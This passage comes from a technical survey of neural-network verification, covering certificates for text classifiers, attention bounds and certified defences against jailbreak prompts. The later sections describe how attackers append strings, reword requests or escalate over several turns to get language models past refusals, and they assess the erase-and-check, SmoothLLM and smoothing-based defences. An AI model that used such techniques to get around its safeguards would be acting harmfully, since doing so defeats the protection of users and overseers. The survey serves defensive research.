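| Several networks | Only by merging them into one file | Yes | Comparing a network with its compressed version |
| Several separate inputs or outputs | No | Yes | A photograph and data about it |
| Values inside the network | No | Yes | Patterns of active units |
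| Declared number type | No | Yes | 32-bit floating point |

To check monotonicity in version 2.0, an engineer declares a network and a second one equal to it. The verifier then searches for two inputs that differ only in xᵢ, where the input with the larger xᵢ gets the smaller output. Under version 1.0, engineers had to merge the copies first, so they verified a different file from the one they deployed, and the verifier couldn't reuse bounds from one copy for the other. The number type also makes the rounding problem explicit, because an author who chooses "real" lets the verifier ignore rounding and accepts that its answer may be unsound for the deployed program.

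The language still can't express some specifications. It has addition, subtraction and multiplication, which are enough for the pendulum's energy, but no sines or exponentials. The power-grid benchmark avoids this limit by computing the violations inside the network. Each file is a test for whether a counterexample exists, so it also can't express a claim about proportions, such as "at most 5 per cent of applicants get a wrong decision".

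Writing a property in VNN-LIB doesn't guarantee that a verifier can handle it. Every main-track benchmark in the 2026 competition was available in version 2.0, but some verifiers fell back to version 1.0 for features they didn't support. Roy and colleagues also let a verifier declare that it accepts only files with a single network.

### When the requirement was already numerical

The relevance gap is comparatively narrow for ACAS Xu because aviation engineers had numerical requirements before anyone trained a network. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that every application needs a function that translates the objects of the problem into the network's input numbers. For an aircraft, this translation is geometry and unit conversion. The harm is also defined numerically, as less than 500 feet of separation. Engineers still have to model how aircraft move and how reliable the sensors are, but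 they can write these assumptions down and test them, as Bak and Tran did when they replaced a claim about advice with a claim about separation.

Numerical inputs alone don't make the gap narrow. Consider an invented credit score that uses income i in thousands of pounds, the number of missed payments m, and the percentage r of past borrowers in the applicant's neighbourhood who failed to repay:

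score = 300 + 4i − 20m − 10r.

The lender approves anyone who scores at least 500. The score rises with income and falls with missed payments, as it should. It satisfies dependency fairness for ethnicity because ethnicity isn't an input. The signs of the weights and the list of inputs are enough to prove these properties of the score.

Two applicants each earn £60,000 and have never missed a payment. The one who lives where r is 2 scores 520 and gets the loan, while the one who lives where r is 8 scores 460 and doesn't. An applicant with a clean record needs an income of £70,000 in the second neighbourhood, compared with £55,000 in the first. If one ethnic group lives mostly in the second neighbourhood because landlords elsewhere once refused its members, the score makes loans harder for them to get as a result of that exclusion. Monotonicity can't reveal this, because it applies only to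 applicants who differ in income alone or in missed payments alone.

Engineers could add a specification that changing r alone must never alter the decision. A verifier would refute it immediately, with these two applicants as the counterexample. But someone first has to decide that neighbourhood should not count, and the lender may answer that it helps predict who will repay. Requiring equal approval rates across ethnic groups would raise another problem, because those rates depend on who applies as well as on the formula.

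## Certificates for word substitutions and regions of embedding space

Local robustness relies on a small ball around an input, but text is discrete and has no natural counterpart to that ball. A pixel can brighten by one step, but there is no comparable step from the word "approved" to another word. Researchers have replaced the ball with lists of permitted substitutes, limits on the number of edits, and regions in the space of vectors that represent words or sentences. Each option gives a verifier a precise set of inputs to check, but that set never quite matches the set of sentences that share a meaning.

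### Lists of substitutes

Let a sentence consist of the words w₁ to wₙ, and let S(wᵢ) be a list that contains wᵢ and its permitted substitutes. The word-substitution property requires

f(w′₁, …, w′ₙ) = f(w₁, …, wₙ) whenever every w′ᵢ is in S(wᵢ).

If a sentence has 20 words with eight substitutes each, the precondition covers 9²⁰ sentences, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹. A computer checking a billion per second would need nearly 400 years.

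Networks that process text first replace each word with a vector from a table, called its *embedding*. In 2019, two groups used this step to cover all the combinations at once (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025, *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*). Jia and colleagues enclosed the embeddings of each word's synonyms in a box and applied interval bounds to the rest of the network. Suppose "good" has the embedding (0.8, 0.2), "great" has (0.9, 0.4) and "fine" has (0.5, 0.1). The box runs from 0.5 to 0.9 in the first coordinate and from 0.1 to 0.4 in the second. For the 20-word sentence, a verifier needs only 180 embeddings to build 20 boxes, which together contain every permitted sentence.

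The boxes also contain points that aren't the embedding of any word in the list, such as (0.5, 0.4), and a proof can fail because of one of these points. The lists also have to be short. If any word could replace any other, each box would enclose the whole vocabulary, and the verifier would have to prove that every sentence of that length gets the same label.

Huang and colleagues studied typing errors that replace a character with one nearby on the keyboard. They built their box later in the network, after the layer that pools all positions into one vector. To do this, they ran the first layers on every single-error variant of a text, at most 206 for a sentence in SST-2 (film reviews labelled positive or negative) and 722 for a text in AG News (news items sorted by topic). They then enlarged the resulting box to cover several errors.

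### Synonyms and meaning

A substitution certificate is useful only if every sentence it covers should get the same answer. Synonym lists don't ensure this, because they match individual words without considering the rest of the sentence. For example, a thesaurus may list "beverage" as a synonym for "drink". In the question "Can I take these painkillers with a drink?", however, "a drink" often means alcohol and "a beverage" usually doesn't, so the right answer may change with the substitution. This matters for a model that answers medical questions, but not for a classifier that only has to recognise them.

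Small shifts in meaning also add up. Replacing "slow" with "dull" and "good" with "decent" turns "The film was slow but good" from a mild recommendation into something closer to a warning. In the set of 9²⁰ sentences, the average sentence differs from the original in nearly 18 of its 20 words.

Researchers sometimes treat a change in a model's output after a word substitution as the model's mistake. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that calls an airline's response to delayed flights "thoughtful". Replacing that word with "polite" can flip a language model's classification of the review, which the paper presents as a vulnerability. But an airline can be polite and still leave its passengers stranded, so a careful reader might also rate the edited review lower.

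Some paraphrases can't be produced by substituting words from a list. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) collects ways of asking a chatbot whether it is human, including "Are you a Robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?" The two questions have different numbers of words, so no word-for-word substitution turns one into the other. A certificate for the first therefore doesn't cover the second, however long the lists are.

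### Counting edits

Abad Rocamora and colleagues replaced the lists with the *Levenshtein distance*, the fewest characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Interval bounds are poorly suited to this distance because insertions and deletions change the length of the input. Allowing one edit also produces up to 33,742 variants of a text in SST-2 and 85,686 in AG News. In one experiment on AG News, an adapted version of Huang and colleagues' method took 31.5 seconds per text and certified 29.1 per cent of the texts. Running the classifier on every variant took 29.1 seconds per text and showed that 62.1 per cent were robust.

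The researchers therefore computed a Lipschitz constant with respect to edits. One edit adds, removes or replaces an embedding, so it changes the embedded text by at most the length of the longest embedding or the largest distance between two embeddings, whichever is greater. Multiplying this limit by a bound for each later layer gives a constant G. One edit can change the margin between two classes by at most G, so a text with margin m is robust to m/G edits, rounded down.

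The table shows results for the training setting with the highest certified accuracy at two edits. IMDB contains longer film reviews. The Fake-News figures come from only 50 texts.

| Data set | Standard accuracy | Robust to one edit, by checking every variant | Certified, one edit | Certified, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.8% | 62.1% | 38.8% | 13.9% |
| SST-2 | 69.7% | 45.2% | 18.7% | 1.8% |
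| Fake-News | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 75.3% |
| IMDB | 69.6% | 61.0% | 28.7% | 6.8% |

Certification takes about a hundredth of a second or less per text, but it requires a classifier trained to have a small Lipschitz constant. On SST-2, these constrained classifiers reached 63 to 67 per cent validation accuracy, compared with 86 to 89 per cent for classifiers of the same small design with ordinary training, which produced no certificates. Always giving the same label would score 55.7 per cent.

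The method applies to convolutional networks that take single characters as input. Extending it to transformers is difficult because attention has no finite Lipschitz constant and a transformer's tokenizer groups characters into tokens, so one edit can change the grouping.

Counting characters instead of words doesn't remove the conflict over "not" either, because changing "now approved" to "not approved" takes a single edit.

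### Voting over reworded sentences

Because randomized smoothing needs no access to a network's weights, Wang and colleagues could apply their version, CluCERT, to ChatGPT-3.5, which they could only query. It works as follows:

1. A language model ranks the words of the input by importance, and the program keeps a fixed number n of them.
2. The program picks s of these words at random to leave alone and replaces the others with similar words, mainly from the lexical database WordNet. It does this 1,000 times.
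3. It groups the variants by meaning and discards those outside the largest group.
4. The language model labels the remaining variants, and the program counts the votes.

Suppose an attacker changes d of the n words. The probability that the s untouched words include none of the changed ones is C(n − d, s)/C(n, s), where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. Let Δ be 1 minus this probability. According to the theorem, the attack can change a label's share of the votes by at most γΔ, where γ is the greatest probability that the label changes when the untouched words include one the attacker changed.

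With n = 20 and s = 4, Δ is 0.20 for one changed word and 0.37 for two. If there are two labels and the leading one has at least 80 per cent of the vote, setting γ to 1, its largest possible value, certifies one changed word, because 0.80 − 0.20 is above one half. It doesn't certify two, because 0.80 − 0.37 is below one half. Wang and colleagues instead set γ to the leading label's own vote share, on the assumption that the model's prediction is roughly independent of which words remain untouched. With γ at 0.8, the lower limit for two changed words becomes 0.505, which is just enough to certify them, but this certificate depends on the assumption.

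A second problem is that the proof assumes the original and attacked sentences yield the same variant whenever the program replaces every word the attacker altered. That would be true if the program blanked words out, as an earlier method called RanMASK does. But CluCERT chooses each substitute based on the word it replaces, so the attacker's word can still affect the variant. If the attacker changes "thoughtful" to "rude", the program might insert "considerate" in the original sentence and "impolite" in the attacked one.

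Wang and colleagues report average certified radii for CluCERT of 1.58 words on SST-2, 3.51 on AG News and 1.16 on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. RanMASK reached 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80. Because of the two assumptions, the CluCERT figures are better read as estimates of stability than as certificates. Even a valid certificate at these radii would cover substitutions that reverse a text's meaning, since the theorem allows the attacker to change "good" to "bad".

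### Bounding attention

Deterministic proofs about transformers have to follow a set of inputs through attention. An attention head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from each token. It scores each token by the dot product of its key with the query of the token being processed. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values. The products and the softmax loosen a verifier's bounds, and several papers from 2026 tighten them.

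Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, bound the products more tightly. If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, xy is at most x and at most y. An earlier verifier always used the same one of these two linear bounds. The smaller of x and y is a better bound but isn't linear. Liu and colleagues write it as x − ReLU(x − y), so they can apply existing methods for choosing good linear bounds on ReLU. They tested this on ten sentiment classifiers, including TinyBERT, a compressed language model, and got tighter results on most of 1,400 tasks.

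*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves the problem exactly for the softmax when the verifier knows only an interval for each score. The average is lowest when the scores of the tokens with the lowest values are at the top of their intervals and all the others are at the bottom. Only the cut-off between the two groups is unknown, so with K tokens there are K + 1 cases to try. The paper proves that no valid bound based on the intervals alone can be tighter. The experiments used images. On a classifier that separates handwritten 0s from 1s, the certified share of correctly classified images rose from 20.3 to 77.8 per cent at a radius of 0.03.

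Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, analyses a whole attention head and shows that lists of substitutes are easier to handle than boxes. Let token j have score sⱼ, and let hⱼ be its value along the direction of interest. The head's output exceeds a number λ exactly when

Σⱼ e^(sⱼ) (hⱼ − λ) > 0.

Once the word that supplies the query is fixed, each term depends on a single word. A program can therefore choose the worst substitute for each word separately, search for the largest λ that the output can reach, and repeat this for each possible query word. For the sentence with 9²⁰ variants, each trial value of λ requires computing only about 1,500 terms.

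Ataei proves that the problem is NP-hard, even with two tokens, if the words range over boxes instead and the query also varies. The boxes that Jia and colleagues used to cover all the substitutes therefore make this step harder in the worst case. But the list method stops working after the first layer, because each token's vector then depends on all the other words it attends to, and the verifier no longer has a separate list for each position.

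For continuous regions, Ataei gives a bound whose error shrinks with the square of the region's radius. The bound was always tighter than those from CROWN and α-CROWN, typically by a factor of four to twenty, on the attention heads of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model from OpenAI.

### Next-token certificates for GPT-2

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied certification to all of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. Their precondition allows every number in every token's embedding to change by up to ε. The postcondition requires the most probable next token to stay the most probable of all 50,257 in the vocabulary. They tested 50 prompts at each radius:

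| Radius ε | Certified | Unchanged under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 98% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 92% | 96% |
| 0.002 | 40% | 90% |

The method replaces the network with a linear approximation around the prompt and adds an allowance for the approximation's error. It compares the most probable token directly with the next 19. For the other 50,237 tokens, it bounds how far the network's final internal vector can move, since that vector determines their scores. This bound causes most of the failures at the largest radius, where the direct comparison alone succeeds for 90 per cent of the prompts.

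Only part of this calculation is a proof. The bounds on attention in the first layer come from formulas that cover every permitted input. At a radius of 0.001, these bounds guarantee for 70.2 per cent of the cases tested that a head's most-attended token stays the same. The allowance for later layers is estimated from samples. The researchers measured the approximation's error at 30 altered inputs and the movement of the final vector at 20, then multiplied the largest values by a safety factor. They raised this factor from 1.5 to 2 after an attack overturned two certified predictions. With the higher factor, no attack overturned a certified prediction in the 150 tests.

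Zhang and colleagues nonetheless call all their results sound, partly because a fully analytical bound exists and is always larger than the sampled one. But the existence of a larger valid bound doesn't show that the sampled bound is valid. On a toy transformer with four layers, the analytical bound was between 75 and 2,000 times the sampled one, and it grows with every layer. The next-token figures are therefore strong evidence of stability, but not proofs of the kind a sound verifier provides.

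Deterministic results for a pretrained transformer's output come from much smaller models. Zhang and colleagues ran α-CROWN on BERT-tiny, a sentiment classifier with 4.4 million parameters, after replacing an activation function that α-CROWN didn't support. The verifier certified eight of ten sentences at a radius of 0.002.

These radii are also very small compared with the distances between words. In BERT-tiny's vocabulary, radii of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3 to 7 per cent of the distance between the two closest tokens (0.030 in ℓ∞) and 1 to 2 per cent of the median distance from a token to its nearest neighbour, so a region of this size around any sentence given to that model contains no other sentence.

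The researchers didn't measure these distances for GPT-2. If its tokens are similarly far apart, each next-token certificate covers a continuum of vectors but only one prompt that people can type. Such a certificate can help against an attacker who feeds vectors directly into the model, but for users who can only type, it adds nothing to what we'd learn by running the model once on that prompt.

### The embedding gap

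Casadio and colleagues call the mismatch between regions of vectors and sets of sentences the *embedding gap*. In image classification, every point in a ball is an image. An embedding turns each sentence into a vector, but most vectors correspond to no sentence. A verifier can therefore prove a property of a region that contains hardly any sentences.

A region can also contain sentences with the wrong meaning. Casadio and colleagues used Vicuna, a language model, to rephrase a message in which a user says they like chatting to humans and asks whether the chatbot is one. One rephrasing, "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", no longer asks what the chatbot is. If its embedding falls inside the verified region, the classifier is guaranteed to treat it as though it still asks whether the chatbot is human.

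Changing the size of the balls doesn't solve the problem. Small balls around known sentences are easy to verify but rarely contain new ones, while larger balls contain more sentences but are harder to verify. Casadio and colleagues therefore build regions from meaning instead of distance:

1. They generate variants of a sentence by changing characters, words or the whole phrasing.
2. They embed the variants and enclose them in a box, which they rotate to fit the points more closely.
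3. They train the classifier against the worst points that an attack finds inside such boxes.
4. They run a verifier on each box.

Rotating a box to fit the points inside it can remove a lot of empty space. An upright box around points on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) has an area of 1. A rotated box 0.1 wide has an area of about 0.14 and leaves out the corners away from the diagonal, where unrelated sentences might lie.

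Regions built this way were easier to verify and more likely to contain new variants than ordinary balls. Casadio and colleagues compared the regions' volumes and attribute the gain partly to size and partly to shape. Training against Polyjuice, the most sophisticated rewording method they used, made classifiers easier to verify however the researchers drew the regions.

Zhang and colleagues also tested regions built from five paraphrases, which were up to 3,500 times as wide as their small balls. They certified attention in the first layer of BERT-tiny, not the model's final answer. Across three sets of paraphrases, one attention head provably kept the same most-attended token in 43 to 57 per cent of cases, and the other did so in 0 to 57 per cent. The small balls had shown no difference between the two heads.

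The annual verification competition includes one such benchmark, safeNLP. Its classifiers have 30 inputs and 128 hidden units. They recognise either questions about whether the user is talking to a machine or requests for medical advice. Casadio and colleagues point out that proposed laws would require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human, so missing a question about this could have legal consequences.

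For this task, the output condition is unusually close to what people want. Once the classifier recognises the question, the system can send a prepared disclosure, so nobody has to judge text written by a language model. The relevance gap lies mainly in the inputs. The classifier receives 30 numbers that another program computes from the user's sentence, and the proof doesn't cover that program. The program may place a new wording of the question outside every verified box, where the certificate doesn't apply. It may also place an unrelated question inside a verified box, in which case the certificate guarantees that the classifier will misclassify it.

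## Certificates against adversarial prompts

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but attackers can often get an answer anyway by adding text to the request. Researchers call such a prompt a *jailbreak*. The added text may be gibberish and longer than the request. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues point out in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) that an attacker doesn't need to make the change hard to notice. Certificates that cover only synonyms or tiny changes are therefore of little use against jailbreaks.

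The property that researchers try to prove instead starts from a harmful request P that a system refuses. Let T(P, d) be the set of prompts an attacker can make from P by adding or changing at most d tokens. The property requires that

for every P′ in T(P, d), the system refuses P′.

T(P, d) usually contains far too many prompts to check one by one. "Refuses" also needs a definition that a program can compute. Some methods use a filter that labels the prompt harmful or safe before the language model answers. Others use an *oracle*, a fixed program that decides whether a response counts as a violation.

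### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues' method, erase-and-check, wraps a simple procedure around a filter. Against text appended to the end of a prompt, it works as follows:

1. Run the filter on the prompt as received.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter on what remains. Then delete the last two tokens, the last three, and so on up to d.
3. Label the prompt harmful if the filter flags any of these versions.

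To prove this, suppose the filter flags a prompt P, and an attacker sends P followed by a string S of at most d tokens. One of the deletions removes exactly S and leaves P, which the filter flags, so the procedure labels the whole prompt harmful.

This argument holds whatever S contains, however the attacker found it, and however the filter works inside. But the program has to run the filter many times, 21 for a received prompt of 30 tokens with d = 20. If the attacker may insert a block anywhere, the program has to try deleting every block of up to d consecutive tokens, which takes about nd runs for a prompt of n tokens, or 411 in the example. If the attacker may scatter the added tokens, the program has to try deleting every subset of up to d tokens, which takes more than a billion runs in the example. With a small, fast filter, Kumar and colleagues needed 0.3 seconds per prompt for blocks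 of up to 30 tokens, but 28 seconds for six scattered tokens.

The guarantee applies to harmful prompts that the filter flags in their unaltered form, so the certified rate is the share of unaltered harmful prompts it flags. Llama 2, a language model instructed to act as the filter, flagged 92 per cent of 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection. DistilBERT, a small classifier trained for the task, flagged all 120 of its harmful test requests. These certified rates are the same whether d is 1 or 1,000. A filter that flagged every prompt, including harmless ones, would have a certified rate of 100 per cent. The method relies entirely on the filter to identify harm, and nobody has proved that the filter does so correctly.

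The risk of refusing a harmless prompt rises with d, because a single mistaken flag is enough to block it. If a filter wrongly flagged one shortened version in a thousand, independently each time, 411 runs would lead it to refuse about a third of harmless prompts. In practice, the errors were much rarer. DistilBERT, which had also trained on shortened versions of harmless prompts, let 98.3 per cent of them through with blocks of up to 30 tokens. Llama 2 had no such training, and its accuracy fell faster as the number of runs grew.

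Some wrong refusals follow from the guarantee itself. If the filter flags "How do I kill someone", erase-and-check must also flag "How do I kill someone's enthusiasm for gambling?", because deleting the last few tokens leaves the first question. The guarantee covers only added tokens, because if the attacker replaces a word of the request, no deletion restores the original.

### Assuming that attacks are fragile

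Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, apply the idea of randomized smoothing to the model's replies:

1. The program makes N copies of the prompt and replaces a fixed share of the characters in each copy with random ones.
2. The language model answers every copy.
3. An oracle judges each answer.
4. The program returns an answer that agrees with the majority verdict.

Their certificate depends on an assumption about the attack. An appended string is *k-unstable* if the jailbreak fails whenever at least k of the string's characters change, and works otherwise. Let p be the probability that a random copy changes at least k of those characters. The probability that SmoothLLM stops the attack is then the probability that at least half of the N copies do so:

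Σ C(N, t) · pᵗ · (1 − p)^(N − t), summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

If a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the attacker's string, and the program changes 24 characters in each copy, then on average 10 of the changes fall in the string. If k is 6, p is about 0.98, and ten copies are almost certain to stop the attack.

Robey and colleagues call the assumption a simplifying one. They support it with measurements in which changing a tenth of the characters in an attack string could cut its success rate to below 1 per cent. In November 2025, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, reported that success declines exponentially as more characters change but doesn't reach zero. For one attack on Llama 2, they fitted the success rate after k changes as

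0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

They therefore replaced the assumption with a weaker one. A string is *(k, ε)-unstable* if copies with at least k changed characters still produce a jailbreak with probability at most ε. This multiplies the lower bound on p by 1 − ε. In their worked case, an operator accepts ε = 0.05. The fitted curve is at 0.058 for five changes and 0.044 for six, so the operator sets k to 6. For the 240-character prompt, this makes p at least 0.93. Kumarappan and Mehrotra recommend ten copies to stop at least 95 per cent of attacks, and their formula gives more than 99.99 per cent for that number of copies.

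That figure is too optimistic, because the formula is valid only if ε holds for each attack string separately, but the fitted curve averages over many strings. Suppose one string in twenty survives every random change and the other nineteen always fail. The average success rate is still 5 per cent, but voting can't stop the surviving string, so SmoothLLM stops only 95 per cent of attacks however many copies it makes. An attacker who finds the surviving string can keep using it.

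Attackers also choose their strings after learning about the defence. Robey and colleagues tried an attack adapted to SmoothLLM and found it no stronger than the ordinary one. Chen and colleagues later built an attack that searches for prompts using the complete defended system. It succeeded on 32 to 38 per cent of 50 AdvBench requests, depending on the model, whereas Robey and colleagues had reported less than 1 per cent for an earlier attack. Chen and colleagues counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success, which may inflate their figure somewhat. They still suspect the defence is weaker than this result suggests, because randomness makes successful prompts harder to find without eliminating them.

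A guarantee that depends on how attacks behave is therefore closer to a forecast. It can help an operator decide how many copies to make against known attacks, but it gives no assurance against someone who looks for an attack that violates the assumption. Kumarappan and Mehrotra fitted their assumption to two attacks on two models with seven billion parameters each.

### Knapsack bounds

Chen and colleagues make no assumption about attacks. They certify a smoothed detector, which scores many random versions of a prompt from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful) and flags the prompt if the average exceeds a threshold τ.

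Suppose the average score for the original prompt is p, and an attacker changes d tokens. The lower bound on the altered prompt's average score is the lowest average that any possible detector could give it while giving the original an average of p. Finding this bound is a knapsack problem in which each random version is an item. An item's weight is the probability of drawing it from the original prompt, and its value is the probability of drawing it from the altered one. The bound is the lowest total value of a knapsack filled to a total weight of p, which is found by adding the items with the least value per unit of weight first.

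The calculation is short if the random versions hide each token with probability β. A version that shows any of the d original tokens can't come from the altered prompt, so its value is zero. These versions have a total weight of 1 − βᵈ. In the remaining versions all d tokens are hidden, and the two prompts look the same. The altered prompt's average score is therefore at least

p − (1 − βᵈ).

With β = 0.1 and two changed tokens, the bound is p − 0.99, so even a perfect detector (p = 1) is guaranteed a score of only 0.01 on the altered prompt. The certificate works only because the researchers set the threshold τ to 0.000046. If the detector answers only yes or no, the method flags a prompt when the detector labels more than about one in 22,000 of its random versions harmful. At a threshold of 0.5, the method couldn't certify even one changed token, and in the researchers' tests, raising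 τ to just 0.1 reduced the certified distances to zero. They chose the low threshold by calibrating it on harmless prompts, but they don't independently estimate how often it would block such prompts in use.

A detector built from GPT-4o had an average certified distance of 2.02 changed tokens on 50 AdvBench requests, using a variant that replaces tokens with random ones instead of hiding them. The average for Vicuna-7B was 1.02. Each certificate uses a million random versions and holds with 99 per cent confidence. In a separate test with Llama-3-8B, the researchers left the first ten tokens of each request alone, added padding at the end, and certified an average of 6.41 changed tokens in the rest. This is not a guarantee against arbitrary appended strings of six tokens, because the method covers only replacements, not insertions or deletions.

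The output condition in all these results is that the detector flags the prompt. Chen and colleagues also describe a version for the language model itself, which would prove that its reply does not begin with "sure", the opening that many jailbreaks are designed to produce. A harmful reply with a different opening would still satisfy that condition. Chen and colleagues consider having an oracle judge the complete reply, but they expect useful certificates of that kind to be hard to obtain.

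A certified distance of two tokens may be close to the largest that makes sense for these short requests. The researchers estimated how many tokens someone would have to change in each request to remove its harmful meaning, and the average was about three. A correct detector should stop flagging a prompt once that meaning is gone, so its certified distance should average no more than 2.12. A detector with a higher average would have to flag some harmless prompts.

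### Hiding part of the prompt

Cheng, Yang and colleagues reported much larger distances in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (February 2026). Their program shows the model the fixed parts of the prompt, such as the system instructions, and a random selection of the user's tokens. It repeats this many times and takes a majority vote on whether to refuse. They also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to recognise harmful requests from incomplete text. With 70 per cent of the tokens visible, they reported an average certified distance of 14.6 tokens against one attack, and certified 73.5 per cent of requests against five changes.

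These certificates depend on a mistake in the theorem. Let ρ be the probability that a random selection contains none of the changed tokens. The theorem states that the majority's lead, as a share of the votes, must exceed 1 − 2ρ, but the threshold derived in its proof is 2 − 2ρ. If each selection contains 70 per cent of the tokens and one token is changed, ρ is 0.3. The stated threshold is then 0.4, but the proof's threshold is 1.4, which is impossible to meet because a lead can't exceed 1.

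A counterexample confirms that the stated condition is wrong. Suppose a model refuses every selection that lacks a particular trigger word. The original request doesn't contain that word, so the model always refuses and the lead is 1. If the attacker replaces one token with the trigger, 70 per cent of the selections contain it, and the majority vote flips.

The proof does give valid certificates when ρ is above one half, which requires showing the model fewer tokens. With 10 per cent of tokens visible, the proof could certify up to six changes, but the fine-tuned model scored only 34.2 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 67.9 per cent when it saw 70 per cent of the tokens. The error doesn't affect Cheng and colleagues' attack tests, in which the success rate of one attack fell from 84.2 to 1.2 per cent.

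### Several turns

An attacker can also spread a request over a conversation. If the worst-case probability of staying safe is p in each turn, the probability of staying safe through all k turns is at least pᵏ. With p = 0.95, that bound falls to 0.60 after ten turns and 0.36 after twenty.

In August 2026, Liu, Chong and colleagues tried to improve on this in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* by assuming that safety carries over from one turn to the next. They represent a conversation as a point in embedding space and define its safety margin as the distance to the nearest unsafe point. Their assumption, *safety persistence*, is that with probability at least β, a safe conversation stays safe after any permitted message and keeps at least a set share of its margin. The probability of staying safe for k turns is then at least βᵏ.

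Liu and colleagues present this as an improvement whenever β is larger than p, but by their own definitions β can't be larger than p, because a conversation can't be more likely to stay safe and keep its margin than it is to stay safe. They estimated β as 0.79 and p as 0.78 for Llama 2, a difference that must come from the estimation.

They also group conversations into clusters and bound the probability of staying safe within each cluster and when moving between clusters. Combining this with persistence gives GPT-4o a bound of 0.55 for five turns and 0.32 for ten. For Llama 2, the bound falls from 0.36 at five turns to 0.02 at twenty. The theorem requires the underlying probabilities to hold for every safe conversation and every permitted message, but the researchers estimated them from 100 samples per cluster, so the bounds are also estimates. A program classifies each conversation as safe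 or unsafe by checking for refusal phrases and unsafe keywords.

The permitted messages are also very limited, since each may differ from a reference message by at most five character edits. Real multi-turn attacks often start with harmless questions and gradually escalate. Liu and colleagues simulated one such attack, Crescendo, and GPT-4o stayed safe in 78 per cent of five-turn trials, which they note is above the bound of 0.55. But they cite earlier work in which Crescendo succeeded almost every time against commercial models in fewer than ten turns, so their simulation may have been a weak version of the attack.

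The table compares the six certificates:

| Work | Changes allowed | Output condition | Main assumption | Model | Certified size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Up to d added tokens | Filter flags the prompt | Filter flags the original request | Llama 2; DistilBERT | 92%; 100% of harmful test prompts, for any d |
| Robey and colleagues | Appended strings that fit the assumption | Oracle finds no violation in the reply | Attack fails once k characters change | Any; examples use Llama 2 | A probability that depends on k, with no fixed distance |
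| Kumarappan and Mehrotra | Appended strings that fit the assumption | Oracle finds no violation in the reply | Attack then succeeds with probability at most ε | Llama 2 | At least 95% of attacks stopped, for k = 6 and ε = 0.05 |
| Chen and colleagues | Replaced tokens | Smoothed detector flags the prompt | None about attacks; very low threshold | GPT-4o | 2.02 tokens on average |
| Cheng and colleagues | Replaced tokens | Majority vote to refuse | Incorrect condition in the theorem | Llama-3-8B, 70% of tokens visible | 14.6 tokens reported; none by the proof |
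| Liu and colleagues | Five character edits per turn | Keyword program finds every turn safe | Safety persists between turns | GPT-4o | Probability of 0.55 over five turns, 0.32 over ten |

### Rephrased requests

An attacker can reword the whole request. Instead of asking "How can I open my neighbour's front door without a key?", a burglar could ask "Which tools would get me into the house next door while the owners are away?" The two questions share only the word "door", so a certificate that allows for a few changed tokens in the first doesn't cover the second. Erase-and-check doesn't connect them either, because deleting tokens can't turn one into the other. The filter may still classify the second question as harmful, but that depends on its ordinary accuracy.

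Increasing the certified distance doesn't help, because it creates the same conflict as with "approved" and "not approved". Replacing "neighbour's" with "own" makes the first question harmless, so any region large enough to include the burglar's rewording would also include a harmless question. Measuring distance in characters has the same problem, since a translation can be just as harmful as the original even though nearly every character is different.

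Random character changes are also less effective against attacks written in coherent language, since a model can often still interpret text with typos. SmoothLLM reduced the success rate of PAIR, an attack that rewords requests, by only about half on Vicuna and GPT-4, but by much more on GPT-3.5.

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes a vote over rewritten versions of the prompt meant to preserve its meaning. In tests with three models and three attacks, this method balanced robustness and ordinary performance better than the other defences tested. To certify such a vote as Chen and colleagues do, one would need a bound on how differently the rewriting program treats two wordings of the same request. For randomly hidden tokens, that bound follows from counting. When a language model does the rewriting, someone would have to prove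 the bound for that model and every pair of prompts with the same meaning.

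## Bounds on the probability of a prohibited response

A language model can refuse a request once and comply the next time, because a sampling program draws each token at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. With greedy decoding, which always picks the likeliest token, a judge model rated 1.6 per cent of the replies harmful. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, the judge rated at least one reply harmful for 74 per cent of the requests. Some of these ratings may be mistakes, since a judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for 63 per cent of requests. Even so, a single refusal is weak evidence that the model will refuse the same request again.

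The certificates against adversarial prompts cover many versions of a prompt. Another line of research fixes the prompt, covers the possible replies, and aims to bound the probability that the sampled reply fails an oracle's check.

The usual approach is to sample replies and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval, which contains the true probability with a chosen confidence 1 − α. If none of n replies is a violation, the interval runs from 0 to 1 − (α/2)^(1/n). For 1,000 replies and 95 per cent confidence, the upper end is 0.37 per cent. The lower end stays at zero until a violation appears in the sample. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* that this can take an enormous number of samples.

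### Searching the tree of replies

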